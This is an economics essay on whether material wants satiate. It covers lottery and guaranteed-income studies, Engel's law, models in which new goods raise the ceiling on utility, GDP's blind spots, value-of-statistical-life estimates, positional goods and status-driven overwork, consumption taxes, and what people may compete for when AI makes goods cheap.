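American lottery winners cut back on work more. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) estimate that each extra dollar of unearned income reduces pre-tax earnings by about 50 cents and raises consumption by about 60 cents, with lower taxes making up the difference. Households with higher incomes reduced their earnings by more. This could be because extra goods are worth less to them, or because they were paid more for each hour they gave up.

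The American trial that gave low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years produced a smaller response. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month, and were two percentage points less likely to be working. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. The difference in payments was $11,400 a year, so they gave up about 13 cents of other income for every extra dollar they received. They knew the payments would stop after three years, which was a good reason not to leave a job, so a permanent income might have had a larger effect.

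By the test above, none of these groups had nearly enough. That is to be expected of people on low incomes, and few of the lottery winners became rich enough to live on $250,000 a year.

But the test assumes that people work for what they can buy for themselves, and many work for other reasons. Some like their colleagues or would be bored at home, and some work long hours to keep up with their neighbours. Others save for their children or give the money away. Startup Daily's *Life hacks* reports that people given $10,000 each in an experiment passed on more than two-thirds of it to family, friends, strangers and charities. So a surgeon with $20 million who still operates every day may not want anything more for herself.

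Stopping work does not show that a person's material wants have run out either. A baker who wins the lottery and gives up her Friday shift values a free Friday more than the goods a day's pay would buy. She may still want those goods, and she may be spending more than ever, on holidays for instance. If the bakery doubled her pay and she came back on Fridays to save for a kitchen extension, that would show that she had still wanted more, but not enough to work for it at the old wage.

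## Limits on each good and the arrival of new goods

Food is the clearest example of a good people want little more of as they get richer. Chai and Moneta (2010) recount in *Retrospectives* that the German statistician Ernst Engel was the first to study systematically how a family's spending depends on its income. In the 1850s he found that the poorer a family is, the larger the share of its budget it spends on food, a pattern economists now call Engel's law.

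Countries follow the same pattern as they get richer. *The evolution of consumption and its welfare effects* (Witt, 2016) reports that food's share of American household spending fell from 42.5% in 1901 to 13.1% in 2002, while income per person rose sixfold. About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Farmers learned to grow far more food per hour, but people did not want much more food, so the country needed far fewer farmers.

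Rising income can shift spending away from food even if relative prices stay the same. Falling food prices can too, if people buy only a little more food in response. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, estimated how much income and prices each contributed to the movement of workers between farming, manufacturing and services in 39 countries since the Second World War. Income accounted for 98% of the within-country shift their model predicts between farming and manufacturing, and at least 73% of the shift between manufacturing and services.

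The economist Timo Boppart had found that income and prices mattered about equally in the United States. Comin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to his treating farming and manufacturing as one sector, and partly to his formula, in which demand for services responds less and less to prices as the economy grows. This dispute affects the result for food less than the result for services.

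Spending on a good can keep growing while its share of the budget shrinks, so a shrinking share does not show satiation. For the average American household, Comin and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in total spending goes with 0.37% more spending on farm products, 0.83% more on manufactured goods and 1.20% more on services. At these rates, a household that doubled its total spending would spend about 29% more on farm products, 78% more on manufactured goods and 130% more on services. The estimates did not differ significantly between households above and below the median income, so there is no sign that richer households are about to stop increasing their spending in these categories.

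American spending on food rose by 46% after inflation between 1901 and 2002. Witt's explanation is that people buy food for more than its calories. The need for calories satiates quickly, but a meal in a Thai restaurant also offers novelty, and people get used to one novelty and look for another. Food companies have good reason to encourage this because they can sell a new flavour or a health product to someone who is already full. Spending on entertainment, which offers little except stimulation, rose 15-fold over the same period.

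Some kinds of spending stop rising with income. Saint-Paul (2017), in *Secular Satiation*, cites work by Moneta and Chai, who compared households at different incomes and found many categories where spending peaked or levelled off. In the 1968 data, spending on leisure services rose with income up to a peak, but the peak was gone in later data. Saint-Paul thinks this is probably because the category came to include new kinds of services. Price changes can also remove a peak, since a similar one in energy spending disappeared after the oil shock of the 1970s.

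### Utility on a fixed list of goods and on a growing one

Economists can describe this pattern with a model in which each good has a ceiling but the list of goods grows. In Trammell and Jones (2026), *When GDP Misleads*, total utility is the sum of what a person gets from each good:

U = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_N(c_N)

N is the number of goods that exist so far, and c₁ is how much of good 1 she consumes. The utility from each good starts at 0 and approaches a ceiling as she consumes more, because even an infinite supply of apples would give her only a limited benefit in a day.

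A simple case of their formula is u(c) = c / (1 + c), which has a ceiling of 1. One unit of a good takes her halfway to the ceiling, and nine units take her 90% of the way. If every good costs the same, she does best to spread her income y evenly over the list, which gives her

U = N × y / (N + y)

| Goods on the list | Income | Utility | Ceiling | Value of an extra unit of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
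| 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.1 | 10 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.25 |

If the list of goods stays fixed at ten, a hundredfold rise in income less than doubles a consumer's utility, and by the end an extra unit of income is worth almost nothing to her. If the list grows as fast as her income, her utility also grows a hundredfold, and an extra unit of income is worth as much as it was at the start. An economist who observed her over a lifetime in which new goods kept arriving might conclude that her utility is linear in income, even though the value of extra income falls steeply when the available goods are held fixed.

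Invention alone can't raise her utility without limit, because with an income of 10 it never passes 10, however many goods there are. The new goods also have to matter as much as the old ones. If each had a ceiling half as high as the one before (1, then 0.5, then 0.25), utility would never pass 2, even with infinitely many goods and unlimited income. The model allows welfare to grow without limit, but it assumes that people will keep inventing things as valuable as those they already have.

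Whether a new product raises the ceiling depends on whether people could have got the same benefit from more of the old ones. In a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagined the medieval Golden Horde as a society whose only consumption good is horses. He thinks a middle-class American today is better off than a middle-class member of the Horde could be with any number of horses. He compares people in the middle of their societies so that the pleasure of owning more horses than anyone else doesn't affect the answer. A loaf of bread twice as big as the old one does not raise the ceiling, because people could already buy two loaves.

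Standard growth models since the 1990s include new products, but they usually assume that a person who can buy only half of the goods can still reach any level of utility by buying enough of them. That assumption is hard to accept for medicine. The banker Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died of an infection in 1836, and nothing then for sale could have done what an antibiotic does.

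### When people have enough of everything on the list

In Saint-Paul's model, each good has a satiation point, so people can have enough of every existing good. He shows that a benevolent planner would never leave people in that state.

Suppose a person has one unit of each of 100 goods, and c units of any good give her c − c²/2 in utility, which is highest, at 0.5, when c is 1. If she gives up 1% of every good, she loses only 0.005 in total, because the last bit of each was worth almost nothing to her. This frees enough resources to make one unit of a new good. Even if inventing that good uses up half of them, the rest make half a unit, which gives her 0.375, or 75 times what she lost.

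This trade might not happen in a market. Firms pay prices for resources that reflect the cost of production, and those prices stay positive even when consumers would not miss the goods. An inventor therefore pays full price for resources that do almost no good in their current use, and may decide that the invention would lose money.

Saint-Paul finds that the same economy could end up as a "leisure society", where people are satiated, work less and less, and growth is slower, or as a "consumer society", where people keep working and new goods keep arriving. The outcome can depend on what people expect. If they expect new goods, they save more to buy them, which lowers interest rates and makes invention cheaper to finance. He compares the two outcomes to the European and American ways of life, but acknowledges that spending data cannot show whether a real economy could have taken the other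 path. If his model is right, people could truthfully say they wanted no more of any good on sale and still be far from the best life their economy could give them.

### Saving for goods that don't exist yet

There is some indirect evidence that new goods keep money valuable. People's caution about financial risk suggests that extra consumption loses value quickly (a high η), but they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, which suggests that it loses value slowly. In Trammell's model both can be true, because by the time they spend their savings there will be more things to buy. The interest rate at which people are content with their saving is

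interest rate = discount rate + η × (growth of consumption − growth of the list)

where the discount rate measures how much less they care about benefits because they come later. Suppose the interest rate is 3%, the discount rate is 1% and consumption grows by 2% a year. On a fixed list, η would be (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, which is log utility. If the list grows by 1% a year, the same figures give η = 2, which implies a ceiling for the goods available at any one time.

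Trammell does not claim that this is the main reason for the puzzle. People would also save more if they expected to develop expensive habits or wanted to keep up with neighbours who were getting richer too. But the example shows that new goods can easily mislead an economist who estimates η from behaviour over time. New goods could also help explain why working hours have fallen so slowly.

### Food and string quartets

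If progress consists largely of new goods, measured economic growth can be a poor guide to it. Trammell and Jones show this with an economy that produces only food until someone invents the string quartet. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) describes a version in which food output grows by 5% a year whether or not anyone plays music, while the supply of quartets, once they are established, grows by 1% a year.

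Statisticians calculate the growth of real GDP by averaging the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. Here that is

GDP growth = food's share × 5% + quartets' share × 1%

As food becomes abundant, people value an extra meal less, and its price falls relative to that of a quartet concert. Spending shifts to concerts until they take almost the whole budget, so GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

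Suppose again that each good gives utility c / (1 + c). People in both worlds start with ten units of food, and in one world they also have one unit of quartets. In the world with quartets, food initially takes about a quarter of spending.

| | Without quartets | With quartets |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth at the start | 5% | 2% |
| GDP growth after a century | 5% | 1% |
| Rise in GDP over the century | 130-fold | 3.5-fold |
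| Utility at the start | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| Utility after a century | 1.00 | 1.73 |

People in both worlds have the same amount of food, so the people with quartets are better off throughout. Introducing quartets gives GDP a one-time boost, but GDP then grows more slowly and eventually ends up lower than in the world that never had them. The 130-fold growth in the world without quartets consists entirely of food for people who were already nearly full.

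Trammell accepts that GDP usually shows which of two countries is better off today, and whether a country is better off than it was a century ago, but he argues that it can rank possible futures in the wrong order. The example depends on output of the new good growing more slowly than output of the old one, and many new goods don't fit that pattern. Output of computer chips, for instance, has grown much faster than output of musical performances. Trammell suggests that a future with more new goods might still have slower measured growth, because researchers have to divide their efforts among more products and makers of a new product often have to learn how to produce it at scale.

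Trammell applies the argument to an economy in which robots can make everything, including more robots. If people kept buying the same mix of goods, output would grow explosively. But if the robots also produced a stream of new goods that were slower to scale up, measured growth could stay modest while people became much better off. He thinks there is about an even chance that growth will never exceed ten times today's rate. He also notes that such forecasts go far beyond experience. After 25 years of 30% growth, output would be about 700 times as large, and he writes that he has no idea how people would then weigh variety against quantity.

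Better price statistics would fix only part of the problem. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) reports on two MIT economists who used AI to read nearly a century of Sears catalogues and adjust prices for improvements in quality. They estimate that American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with about tenfold on existing price indexes. But this kind of adjustment treats a better product as a larger quantity of the old one, so it can't account for the antibiotic that Rothschild needed, which no quantity of older goods could have replaced.

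### What people pay to avoid a small risk of death

Trammell and Jones propose a measure of progress that needs no estimate of consumption or inflation. It starts from the extra pay people demand for dangerous work. Suppose each of 10,000 workers would give up $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, or VSL.

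A person who dies loses all the utility she would have got from the rest of her life. The amount she will pay to avoid a small risk of this depends on how good she expects that life to be and on how much she would miss the money:

VSL = lifetime utility / value of an extra dollar

The VSL can therefore rise because life has got better or because a dollar matters less. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to tell these apart. If someone can earn 5% on her savings and discounts the future by 1% a year, she will keep saving until a dollar next year is worth about 4% less to her than a dollar now. So the value of an extra dollar falls each year by the interest rate minus the discount rate, and

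growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + discount rate − interest rate

They apply this to the United States with a discount rate of 1%. For 1940 to 1980, they use VSL estimates that the economists Costa and Kahn derived from wages in risky jobs. For 2024, they use the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million.

| Period | Yearly growth in VSL | Interest rate | Yearly growth in lifetime utility |
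|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Growth of 2.3% a year for 84 years makes lifetime utility about seven times as high. If Trammell and Jones instead assume that the VSL rose in proportion to income, the rise is fivefold. The usual method applies a fixed utility curve to measured consumption. With log utility, it gives only about a doubling, and a curve with a ceiling would give even less. Trammell and Jones suggest that the gap comes from new and better goods, which raised the ceiling on utility.

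The figures by decade make this less convincing. In the table's version, lifetime utility grew 2.7-fold in the 1940s alone, and leaving out that decade reduces the total gain to about 2.5-fold. The negative figure for 1980 to 2024 adds up to a fall of about 20%, even though that period brought the internet and large advances in medicine. This fall may come from joining two series that don't match. In an earlier post, Trammell (*Utility Growth and the VSL*) warned against extending Costa and Kahn's estimates with current government figures, because different methods give such different values.

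The choice of interest rate matters even more. Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to the rate on short-term government debt, since investors accept a low return on such debt partly because it is so convenient to hold. Each further point lowers the estimated growth of lifetime utility by a point a year, which more than halves the total over 84 years. These are the results when the VSL rises in proportion to income:

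| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Government debt rate | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher (their main estimate) | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | about 1 |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 |

Adding two points gives a result close to the usual doubling, while adding four implies that Americans' lives are less than half as good as they were in 1940. Trammell and Jones acknowledge this sensitivity, and their first presentation of the result was labelled "preliminary and incomplete". The method is a clever way to look for a rising ceiling, but the data can't yet establish that there was one.

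The VSL can also rise for reasons unrelated to how good life is. Trammell mentions that people may have become more afraid of death, perhaps because fewer believe in heaven, or may have changed their minds about how dangerous certain jobs are. He suspects several such factors together explain the gap.

### Wants that people learn

All these models assume that people miss out on a benefit when they lack a good that hasn't been invented yet. Witt, like Galbraith, doubts this, because people learn many of their wants from the goods themselves. They may associate a new product with something they already enjoy, or make it part of their goals. In Witt's example, buying a smartphone would be a waste of money by people's own standards before they learn to want one, but going without one would be a sacrifice afterwards. He sees no neutral way to choose between the two standards, so he thinks it is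 an open question whether growth driven by learned wants makes people better off.

People's spending does not show whether a new good has made them better off. Suppose a phone raises a woman's utility from 5 to 6. Alternatively, suppose the arrival of phones first lowers her utility from 5 to 4, because her friends now arrange everything by phone and she feels left out, and buying one brings it back to 5. In both cases buying the phone adds one unit of utility, so she will pay the same for it, but the invention has made her better off only in the first case. Saint-Paul concedes in a footnote that models like his cannot distinguish a genuine want for a new product from an artificially created one.

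Witt's objection is much weaker when new goods serve wants that people already had, so a growing list of goods raises welfare most clearly in those cases. Rothschild did not need to learn to want to survive an infection, so antibiotics were an improvement by the standards of people who had never heard of them. The same is true of anaesthetics, and of a washing machine that spares someone a day of scrubbing. The objection is stronger for a slightly better phone, and stronger still for purchases made to keep up status, where Witt expects each person's spending to cancel out everyone else's.

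The value people put on their own lives could in principle separate the two cases of the phone. If phones only cured a dissatisfaction that they had created, people would have no more to lose by dying than before, and the estimate of lifetime utility would stay the same. But this method can't distinguish a twelvefold gain from a loss, so it is far too imprecise to detect the effect of a phone.

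## Goods valued for rank and the cost of competing for them

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Thorstein Veblen argued that people buy expensive things partly to show their social rank. He called this conspicuous consumption and thought wasteful purchases served the purpose best, since only the rich can afford waste. Fifty years later, James Duesenberry added that people copy what they see better-off people buying, which he called the demonstration effect.

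Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that economic growth can supply ever more food and clothing but cannot give everyone a quiet house in unspoilt countryside or a job at the top of a firm. He introduced the term "positional goods" for such things. As people satisfy their other wants, he argued, they spend more of their income competing for positional goods, and most of them fail to get what they compete for.

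In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), Robert Frank argued that rank matters more for some goods, such as houses and cars, than for others, such as leisure and insurance. As a result, people spend too much on houses and keep too little free time, even though each chooses sensibly given what everyone else does.

### Sea views, watches and school places

Houses with a sea view are positional goods because coastline is limited. Their owners may not care what other people have, but they had to outbid others to get the view.

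The makers of an expensive watch could produce millions of them, but then the watch would no longer show that its owner was rich, and people who wanted to show this would buy something else. People may want such goods for reasons other than vanity. Adam Smith observed that women needed better clothes in England than in Scotland to appear in public without shame.

A place at a selective school brings a material advantage. If employers hire the best-qualified applicants first, a rival's better education harms an applicant even if the applicant feels no envy. *Keeping Up by Working More* (Obst, 2025) contrasts such competitive disadvantages, which economists call non-psychological externalities, with the envy that a neighbour's new car may cause.

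If people stopped caring what others thought of them, demand for the watch would collapse, but demand for the sea view would hardly change. Parents would still compete for school places as long as good jobs were scarce. Bidding for a view mostly moves money to the seller, though buyers may work longer to afford it, but watches and exam tutoring use up labour that could have produced something else.

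### Choosing between imaginary worlds

In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway devised the standard way to measure concern for rank. They asked people, for example, whether they would rather earn $50,000 in a world where others earn $25,000, or $100,000 where others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both. About half preferred the lower income that put them ahead. Respondents cared most about rank in physical attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in vacation time. Given a choice between one week of vacation when others had none and two weeks when others had four, only 20% chose the single week.

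In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany similar questions. Of these, 33% preferred receiving €3,000 a month while others receive €2,000 over receiving €4,000 while others receive €6,000. Fewer chose the better rank for leisure (25%) or debt (16%). A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the better rank than the better absolute level. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank for every item except debt, which is some evidence that the questions measure what they are meant to.

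A single choice shows only whether someone's concern for rank is above or below a certain level. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, used a series of choices to estimate how strong it is. They asked 325 Costa Rican students which of two societies would be better for an imagined grandchild, and assumed that the students' answers followed the formula

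utility = x^(1−γ) × (x / X)^γ

where x is the grandchild's income and X is the average. The exponent γ (gamma) is the degree of positionality, the share of the benefit from a little extra income that comes from improved standing.

In society A, the grandchild earns 300,000 colones a month (about $1,000) and the average is 360,000. In society B the average is 240,000, and the grandchild's income falls from 300,000 to 200,000 over seven questions. A student who finds the two societies equally good when the grandchild would earn 245,000 in B has

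γ = ln(300 / 245) / ln(360 / 240) = 0.5

The average for income was 0.45, so on this estimate 45% of the benefit of a small raise comes from standing. The students answered similar questions about particular goods, which an employer would provide:

| Good | Average degree of positionality |
|---|---|
| Housing | 0.56 |
| Cars | 0.55 |
| Income | 0.45 |
| Insurance | 0.41 |
| Vacation | 0.41 |

The order is as Frank would expect, but the gaps are small. Even for cars, almost half of the benefit does not depend on what cars other people have.

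Very few of the students were near the average of 45%. The degree of positionality was below 0.125 for 44% of them, and half of this group preferred the richer society even when the grandchild would earn the same in both. At the other extreme, 31% of the students still chose society B when the grandchild would earn only 200,000 there. This choice is strange because 200,000 is the same fraction of the average in B as 300,000 is in A, so the grandchild would have a third less money and no better relative income. The answers from this 31% account for about 70% of the average, and Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some students followed a simple rule to save effort. The true figure could easily be well below 45%.

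### Neighbours, lottery winners and colleagues

Hypothetical choices have no real consequences, so we should also check whether people are less happy when those around them earn more. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2004) compared the happiness of Americans with partners to average earnings in their areas, which had about 150,000 people each. He used 8,944 observations from surveys in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He predicted each area's earnings from its mix of jobs and the national pay for those jobs, so that a local slump that lowered both pay and happiness would not distort the result.

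People with richer neighbours were less happy than people with the same income and poorer neighbours. In Luttmer's preferred correction for badly measured incomes, each unit of log income raised a person's happiness by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and each unit of neighbours' log earnings lowered it by 0.28. Doubling only that person's income would raise their happiness by 0.25 points, but doubling the neighbours' earnings as well would reduce the gain to 0.06. Comparison with neighbours would cancel about three-quarters of the gain from growth, which would help to explain why average happiness has risen so little. The estimates are also consistent with comparison cancelling the whole gain.

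The effect was stronger among people who often socialised with their neighbours, as one would expect if they were comparing themselves with them. People in richer areas also worried more about money and quarrelled more about it with their partners, which suggests that they were not just rating their happiness more strictly. The evidence from changes over time is weaker. When Luttmer followed individuals between the two surveys, the estimate was similar but uncertain, and for people who had stayed in the same area it was too imprecise to be useful.

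Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery randomly draws a postal code, with about 19 households on average, and residents who have bought tickets win cash and a new BMW. About a third of households in a typical winning code received a prize, worth roughly eight months' income. In *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock*, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2008) found that the prizes affected spending by winners' neighbours on cars and on renovating the outside of their homes, two of the most visible things a household can buy. In a later version, *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and their Neighbors* (2010), people who had not entered the lottery but lived next door to winners had significantly higher car consumption than other non-entrants.

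The neighbours were no less happy six months later, but the winners were no happier either. A survey that cannot detect the effect of winning eight months' income would probably also miss the effect of living next to a winner, so this result is only weak evidence against Luttmer's finding.

Studies in which employees learn what others at work earn also find that comparison matters, though it does not always make people compete. In research that Obst reviews, unequal pay lowered job satisfaction and led more people to quit. Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that employees worked fewer hours after learning about pay differences with their peers, but put in more effort after learning that their managers earned more. Employees can see a colleague's higher salary as unfair but a manager's as something to work towards.

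### Being rich and being seen to be rich

People who want to be richer than others may want to know it privately or want others to know it. Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, separated these motives by adding a third element to the imaginary worlds: what other people think your income is. In their main experiment, Americans would give up 0.16% of their own income to lower average income by 1%, and 0.26% to have others think them 1% richer. Privately knowing they were ahead mattered at most 19% as much as being seen to be ahead, and the best estimate was that it did not matter at all.

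These averages combine people who want opposite things. An estimated 41% would give up income to make others richer, perhaps because richer neighbours pay for better public services. Another 31% would rather look poorer than richer, which makes sense for people who fear theft or requests for loans.

To get around embarrassment, Bottan and colleagues paid these participants for correctly predicting what most others would choose, instead of asking them what they wanted. They assumed that people project their own wishes onto others. When they asked a separate group directly, people on average preferred to be thought poorer, which the researchers put down to a taboo on vanity. But they also cite a study in which most people said they cared less about status than others do. If people exaggerate each other's vanity, the predictions will overstate how much people care about status.

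*See it to believe it* (Alves, Leites and Salas, 2025) used real prizes to test the role of visibility. Uruguayans aged about 20 divided ten lottery tickets between a piece of jewelry and a mattress, each worth $350. Beforehand, they learned that a close friend had received 30 tickets for the jewelry, the mattress or an unnamed good. The researchers had chosen at random which good the friend's tickets were for.

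Hearing that the friend had tickets for the mattress made no difference. When the friend had tickets for the jewelry, participants whose parents were no better educated than the friend's put 0.8 more tickets on jewelry, while those with better-educated parents put 1.4 fewer. The average was 4.4 tickets. The first group seem to have been trying to match the friend, and the second to set themselves apart. The two responses cancelled out, so looking only at the average would have hidden both. The friends had not chosen their tickets, so participants could not have learned from them which prize was better. This is an advantage over the Dutch study, where neighbours may have learned something about cars.

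### Working to keep up

Status can also affect how long people work. Obst asked German students to choose for a future relative who earns €26,000 a year for a 35-hour week. The relative could either earn €4,000 more or work five fewer hours. In one version, half of his peers take the money and half take the time, so his choice puts him above or below their average income. In the other, the students choose for the relative and all his peers together, so everyone's income stays equal.

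When rank was at stake, 47% chose the money, compared with 36% when it was not. Among students who had chosen rank over income in a question like Solnick and Hemenway's, 50% chose the money when rank was at stake and 29% when it was not. Among the other students, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

Comparison most clearly made students more willing to work when the money was for clothes, food, pensions or their children's education. Contrary to what Veblen would have predicted, it had no clear effect for cars or jewelry, and a good's visibility did not predict the size of the effect. With about 140 students and 19 kinds of spending, some of these results may be due to chance. The main result is still useful, because some students made a choice for one person that they would not have made for everyone.

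A simple model shows how such choices add up to a race. Suppose each person's utility is

u = ln c + β ln(c / C) + ln(1 − h)

Here c is her consumption and C is average consumption. She works a share h of her available time and takes the rest as leisure. β (beta) measures how much she cares about her standing. She earns w for each unit of time she works and spends it all, so c = wh.

She cannot change the average by herself. She therefore works until the gain from a little more income, including the gain in standing, equals the loss of leisure:

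(1 + β) / h = 1 / (1 − h), so h = (1 + β) / (2 + β)

With β = 0.8 she works 64% of her time. But everyone else does the same, so her consumption equals the average, c / C is 1, and the middle term is zero. They have all worked longer and nobody has moved ahead. If they could choose their hours together, that term would drop out from the start, and the best choice would be

1 / h = 1 / (1 − h), so h = 1/2

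No individual can bring about shorter working hours for everyone. Even if everyone worked half as long, anyone who worked slightly longer would move ahead and be better off until the others caught up.

The degree of positionality in this model is β / (1 + β), so β = 0.8 gives 44%, close to the Costa Rican estimate. Other studies imply very different races:

| Evidence | Degree of positionality | Approximate β | Time worked (best: 50%) | Rise in everyone's consumption that would be worth as much as ending the race |
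|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottan and colleagues | 16% | 0.2 | 55% | 1% |
| Alpizar and colleagues | 45% | 0.8 | 64% | 9% |
| Luttmer | 76% | 3.2 | 81% | 61% |

The wage does not appear in the model's solution, so competition for rank causes the same overwork at any level of productivity. If productivity rises tenfold, people consume ten times as much and are better off, but they still work 64% of the time when half would be best.

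That result depends on log utility. If the benefit of consumption has a ceiling, the waste gets worse as people get richer. Suppose we replace ln c with −1/c, keep β at 0.8 and set the starting wage so that working half the time is again best for everyone:

| Productivity | Time worked that is best for everyone | Time people actually work |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 50% | 62% |
| 10 times | 20% | 48% |
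| 100 times | 7% | 45% |

As productivity rises, people need to work less to get nearly everything that consumption can give them, but the time they actually work never falls below 44%. Eventually they work almost entirely to keep their rank. Material wants could therefore be nearly satisfied while people kept working long hours and buying more. This assumes that people care about rank as much as ever when goods are abundant, and that working longer still raises their rank.

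### Reasons to doubt the size of the race

Other people's success can encourage people who expect their own turn to come. Albert Hirschman compared this to a traffic jam in a tunnel, where stuck drivers at first feel better when the next lane starts to move. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) lists such expectations among four ways in which others' incomes can affect a person, along with public goods, the cost of living and direct feelings such as envy. Using American data, it finds that, overall, well-being is higher where people nearby are richer and lower where people across the wider region are richer. Luttmer's areas are much larger than a neighbourhood, so his result may not apply to immediate neighbours.

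Researchers also do not know with whom people compare themselves. Luttmer found signs that people respond mainly to neighbours with a similar education, though the estimates were imprecise. Mageli, Mannberg and Heen (2021), in *With whom, and about what, do we compare?*, expected people to care more about outdoing friends and colleagues than strangers, but more people chose rank when the comparison was with an anonymous member of society. One possible reason is that choosing rank in their survey meant choosing a world where the others earned $4,300 a month rather than $7,900. People may not want their friends to earn less, even if they compare themselves with those friends all the time.

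The race also depends on people caring less about their rank in leisure than in consumption. If they also envy each other's free time, each has a reason to work less, which offsets the pressure to work more. The Costa Rican students' degree of positionality for vacation was 0.41, almost as high as for income. Adding a term for relative leisure of that strength to the model cuts working time from 64% to 51%, which almost eliminates the race. But Solnick and Hemenway's respondents cared much less about their rank in vacation time. Alpizar and colleagues warn that their own figure may be too high, because the students could see everyone's vacation on the page as clearly as everyone's car, which is rarely possible in life.

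### Frank's tax on spending

Since people who stop competing on their own fall behind, Frank proposed in *Luxury Fever* (1999) that governments slow the competition for everyone with a progressive consumption tax. Each household would subtract its annual savings from its income and pay tax on the difference, at rates that rise with spending. A family that earned $300,000 and saved $60,000 would be taxed on $240,000, and would pay its highest rate only on the last part of that amount. Rich families would build smaller houses, but their neighbours would too, so the ranking of houses by size would stay the same.

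The race model gives a reason to make the tax progressive. A flat tax acts like a lower wage, and people in the model work the same hours at any wage, so a flat tax alone doesn't change their hours. The government must either return the revenue in equal shares or make the tax rate rise with spending. With β = 0.8, people work half their time if earning 1% more lets them consume only about 0.56% more, so the tax has to remove the 44% of the gain that comes from standing.

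The main objection to such a tax is that it gives weight to envy. The economist Martin Feldstein argued that governments should worry about poverty, not about the rich getting richer, since a gain for the rich that takes nothing from anyone else is an improvement. He conceded that this fails for "spiteful egalitarians", who feel worse off when they see others prosper. Luttmer found evidence that many people feel this way, but accepted that a government might refuse on moral grounds to consider the feeling.

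In the race model, when everyone works less in the same proportion, nobody's rank changes and everybody gains leisure that is worth more to them than the lost consumption. The case for the tax therefore holds even if the government gives no weight to envy. Feldstein's objection is much stronger against a tax whose benefit is that some people feel better because others have less.

Frank's tax would also fall on people who are not competing for rank. A surgeon who works long hours to pay for the travel she loves, and never thinks about what others have, would pay the same rate as a colleague who wants the largest house in town. If 44% of people care little or nothing about rank, as the Costa Rican answers suggest, there may be many people like her.

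Governments could instead tax each good according to how positional it is. Alpizar and colleagues derive the rate

tax = (α − α₀) / (1 − α)

where α (alpha) is the good's degree of positionality and α₀ is that of leisure, which the government cannot tax. Their averages imply a tax of 31% on cars, 34% on housing and nothing on insurance. If people do not care about their rank in leisure at all, the same formula gives 122% on cars, 127% on housing and 69% on insurance.

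## What people may compete for when AI makes goods cheap

If everybody had a machine that made any object for free, owning a luxury watch would no longer show that someone was rich. But people's time would still be limited, so those who cared about rank might turn to things that use up other people's time, such as a hand-sewn coat or a private chef. If so, the wish for status would keep people in work even when machines could make everything more cheaply.

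Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict a similar outcome from AI. They expect the cost of any work whose results machines can measure to fall towards the cost of computing power and energy. People would still earn money by checking risky work, by taking responsibility for it, and in what the paper calls the "status games economy", where "verifiably human involvement becomes a luxury status symbol". Customers would pay someone to knit a scarf by hand because her attention is scarce, and digital certificates would prove that a person had made it. This forecast is theoretical and does not measure what anyone will pay.

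### Imas's argument

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, works out how spending might change:

1. AI makes commodities much cheaper. These are goods that are worth the same to the buyer whoever made them.
2. Lower prices raise people's real incomes.
3. Richer people spend a larger share of their money on different things, as they did when spending moved from food to services.
4. Many of those things will be goods and services that people value partly because a human being made or provided them. Imas calls this the relational sector.
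5. Sellers can't automate these things without making them less valuable. They therefore become expensive relative to everything else and take up a growing share of spending.

The relational sector includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare, hospitality, crafts and the arts. A job can also be partly relational. For example, AI might do all of a doctor's work except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them.

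Imas expects demand for these things to keep growing because part of that demand is comparative. He follows the literary scholar René Girard, who argued that people want things because others want them. Imas adds that people want them even more when others can't have them. Like Keynes's relative needs, this want doesn't go away as everyone gets richer.

Imas had earlier examined the worry that satiation could shrink the economy. If machines took over most paid work and their owners had already bought everything they wanted, demand could collapse. Imas called this very implausible in a June 2026 discussion with Philip Trammell, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The owners would have to reach a hard limit on their spending and also stop investing. The desire for status makes such a limit even less likely.

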